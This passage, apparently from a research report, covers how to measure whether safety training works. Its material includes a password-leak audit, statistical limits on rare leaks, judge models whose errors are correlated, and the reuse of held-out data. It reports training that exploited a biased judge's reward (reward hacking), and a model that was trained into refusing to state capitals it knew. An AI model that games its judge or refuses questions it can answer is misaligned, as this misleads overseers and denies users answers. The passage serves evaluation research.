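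A fair baseline is the best constant estimated from the training tasks. A forecast that cannot beat it gains nothing from those tasks. A developer can also add test tasks with varied levels of risk. If every task's worst case is at the maximum risk, the test cannot show whether a forecaster would recognise a safer task.

### A different measure of failure

The password game's risk score misses leaks after the first token, so Schwarzer and Niekum sampled longer replies from the 4-billion-parameter models and searched them for the password. For each combination of three seeds and seven held-out passwords, they used 96 prompts: the 32 that had been riskiest for the original model and 64 chosen at random. They sampled four replies of up to 64 tokens to each prompt, which gave 3 × 7 × 96 × 4 = 8,064 replies per training method.

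| Model | Leaks at the first token | Leaks only later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 218 | 170 | 388 |
| Trained directly for low risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained for forecastability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit found leaks in the original model, which shows that it can detect them. Without this baseline, zero leaks after training might only mean that the search did not work. The first-token measure would have missed 44% of the original model's leaks.

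Zero leaks still do not imply a zero leak rate. If each reply leaks independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 8,064 replies, the limit is about 0.04%. But the replies are not independent, because replies to the same prompt are alike and so are replies about the same password. The limit depends heavily on how strong this clustering is:

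| Assumption | Independent trials | Upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply is independent | 8,064 | 0.04% |
| Each prompt leaks in all four replies or in none | 2,016 | 0.15% |
| Each password leaks in all its replies or in none | 21 | 13% |

The truth probably lies between the extremes. A standard approximation for clustered samples is

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

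where m is the number of replies in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between two replies in the same cluster. Each password has 384 replies. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the 8,064 replies to about 1,670 effective trials and raise the limit to 0.18%. A developer could estimate ρ roughly from how unevenly the original model's leaks are spread over the passwords.

The limit also applies only to this mixture of prompts. Training may have changed which prompts are riskiest, and the adversarial prompts were optimised against the original model, so an attacker who optimised new ones against the trained model might do better. A search for the password itself can miss a reply that spells it backwards or gives a strong hint. The audit is good evidence that training did not simply move the leaks to later in the reply, but it provides little information about rare leaks.

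To rule out a leak rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million independent replies without a leak, some 370 times as many as in the audit. If one leak appeared, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 million. A model that leaked once in a million replies would still leak about a thousand times in a billion. Direct checks can therefore test whether a risk score still tracks the harm where failures are fairly common, but for rarer failures a developer has to extrapolate.

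### Judges that share errors

A text search can find a password, but recognising harmful advice takes judgement. Human judgement is expensive, so developers often use a second model as a held-out judge. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model as the judge and defined its scores as the truth, so it could not share an error with the proxy. When a developer uses a larger model to check a smaller one, the two may share errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to real settings, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated.

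*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies another favourable case, in which the training judge was deliberately given a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise, and a clean judge was kept for comparison. In six of eight settings, training eventually exploited the bias, and the training judge's reward typically kept rising while the clean judge's fell or levelled off. The comparison revealed the gaming because the clean judge lacked the bias, but a real second judge may share the first one's biases.

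*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often this happens. Judges chose the better of two replies, and a choice counted as an error if it disagreed with a trusted label. The ten judges were five open models, each used with two kinds of prompt, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula for clustered samples, applied to judges instead of replies, the ten gave as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

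More capable judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. On a set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Using judges from different providers did not lower the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the three judges were right only 71% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

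A short calculation shows what this means for a held-out judge. If two judges are each wrong with probability e, and their errors have correlation ρ, the second repeats a given error of the first with probability

e + ρ(1 − e).

With e = 8% and ρ = 0.56, the second judge would miss about 60% of the first judge's mistakes, despite being right 92% of the time. If the judges were independent, it would miss 8%.

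A weaker judge may catch more of a leading model's mistakes. The open models that Hossain and colleagues tested with the same kind of prompt were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with the leading models' errors. Such a judge would repeat about 45% of a leading model's mistakes. It would also disagree with about a third of that model's correct verdicts, so it is more useful for choosing cases for people to examine than for deciding cases itself. All these correlations come from ordinary replies. They may be lower on replies optimised against one judge, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained reward models often disagreed about such replies.

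Other studies also found strongly correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these cases, the judges wrongly labelled the item a contradiction, which suggests a shared bias towards that label. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly all pairs of models, when both are wrong, agree more often than chance predicts, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors.

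### A blind spot for one kind of input

Shared errors matter most when they affect a whole kind of input, because training can then spread them to inputs it never used. Yue and Vance found this with strict judges that accepted only about a third of the untrained model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B could name 187 capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training with one such judge, it answered "I don't know" when asked for 98% of them, though it still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

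The untrained model gave a correct answer about a former state on only 12 of the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of these answers. To test whether these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand and left the others unchanged. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the trained model refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

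The loss did not appear in the usual averages. The models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections. The loss appeared when Yue and Vance tested one kind of question separately against known answers. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained with it refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

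Although this experiment concerned unnecessary refusals rather than harm, a harm judge that misses one kind of dangerous reply could have a similar effect, and a second judge that misses the same kind would not detect it. Developers should therefore break down held-out results by kind of input and have people check a sample of each kind, including replies that every judge accepted.

### Using held-out data more than once

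A held-out test loses its value when a developer uses it to choose between runs. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that each leak on 1% of prompts, and tests them all on 300 held-out prompts. Each model has about a 5% chance of showing no leaks. If the models' results are independent, the chance that at least one shows none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer picks that model and reports with 95% confidence that its leak rate is below 1%, the claim is wrong. On 300 fresh prompts, the same model would leak three times on average.

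The same problem arises when a developer tunes the judge instead of the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge tuned on 15 code directories agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54 and each directory counts once, agreement on the other 39 was 41%.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They then kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero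 in each. A simple vote of 500 of these attributes was right over 63% of the time on both sets.

The 63% accuracy can be derived. A random correlation is more than one standard deviation above zero 16% of the time, and more than one below zero equally often, so roughly 500 attributes (about 2 × 0.16² × 10,000) pass the filter by luck. In the held-out set, each has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the label, and one such attribute alone would give an accuracy of 50.6%. Combining 500 of them multiplies the advantage by √500, to 0.34 standard deviations. A normal variable whose mean is 0.34 standard deviations above zero is positive 63% of the time.

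Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which restricts what the analyst learns from the held-out set. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the training and held-out averages are close, the program returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the same experiment, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size.

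Thresholdout's guarantee covers averages of bounded quantities over independent samples. The highest risk score in a deployment set is not an average, so the guarantee does not directly cover a tail forecast. A second method, SparseValidate, allows any yes-or-no question about the held-out set but limits how many questions can be asked and how many can be answered "yes". Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a developer tests up to 100 versions, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass, the chance that a dangerous version passes by luck is at most 1%. If the developer also saw detailed scores after each test, they could adapt the next version to the test set, and this limit would no longer hold.

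When Schwarzer and Niekum chose between saved versions of a model, they avoided the problem by using training-side error instead of held-out error. In the hardened game with the 8-billion-parameter model, the versions with the lowest training-side error had an average improvement factor of 131 on held-out passwords, compared with 29.5 for the final versions. Choosing between versions this way can therefore improve held-out results without invalidating the held-out test.

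### Measurements to report together

No single measurement covers all the routes, so a developer should report at least five, with values from before and after training:

- The level of risk, as the worst and the median risk score on held-out tasks.
- The forecast error, in absolute terms, for several deployment sizes and alongside the best constant. Improvement factors depend on how the developer averages them. For the same ten runs of the smallest model in the hardened game, the mean of the individual factors was 510, but the ratio of the pooled errors was 171.
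- The spread of the highest scores. In another set of runs on that game, training divided the squared forecast error by 185. After Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to about their original spread, the error was five times as large as before training, so by this measure the gain came from compression.
- Capability, from complete replies to ordinary prompts. In the original password game, models trained directly for low risk answered normally on at most 9 of 16 prompts, compared with 15 for the untrained model. Even 16 normal replies out of 16 would only show that the failure rate is probably below 17%.
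- A measure of harm that played no part in training or in choosing the model, with the number of failures, the number of trials and how the trials are clustered, so that readers can calculate an upper limit themselves.
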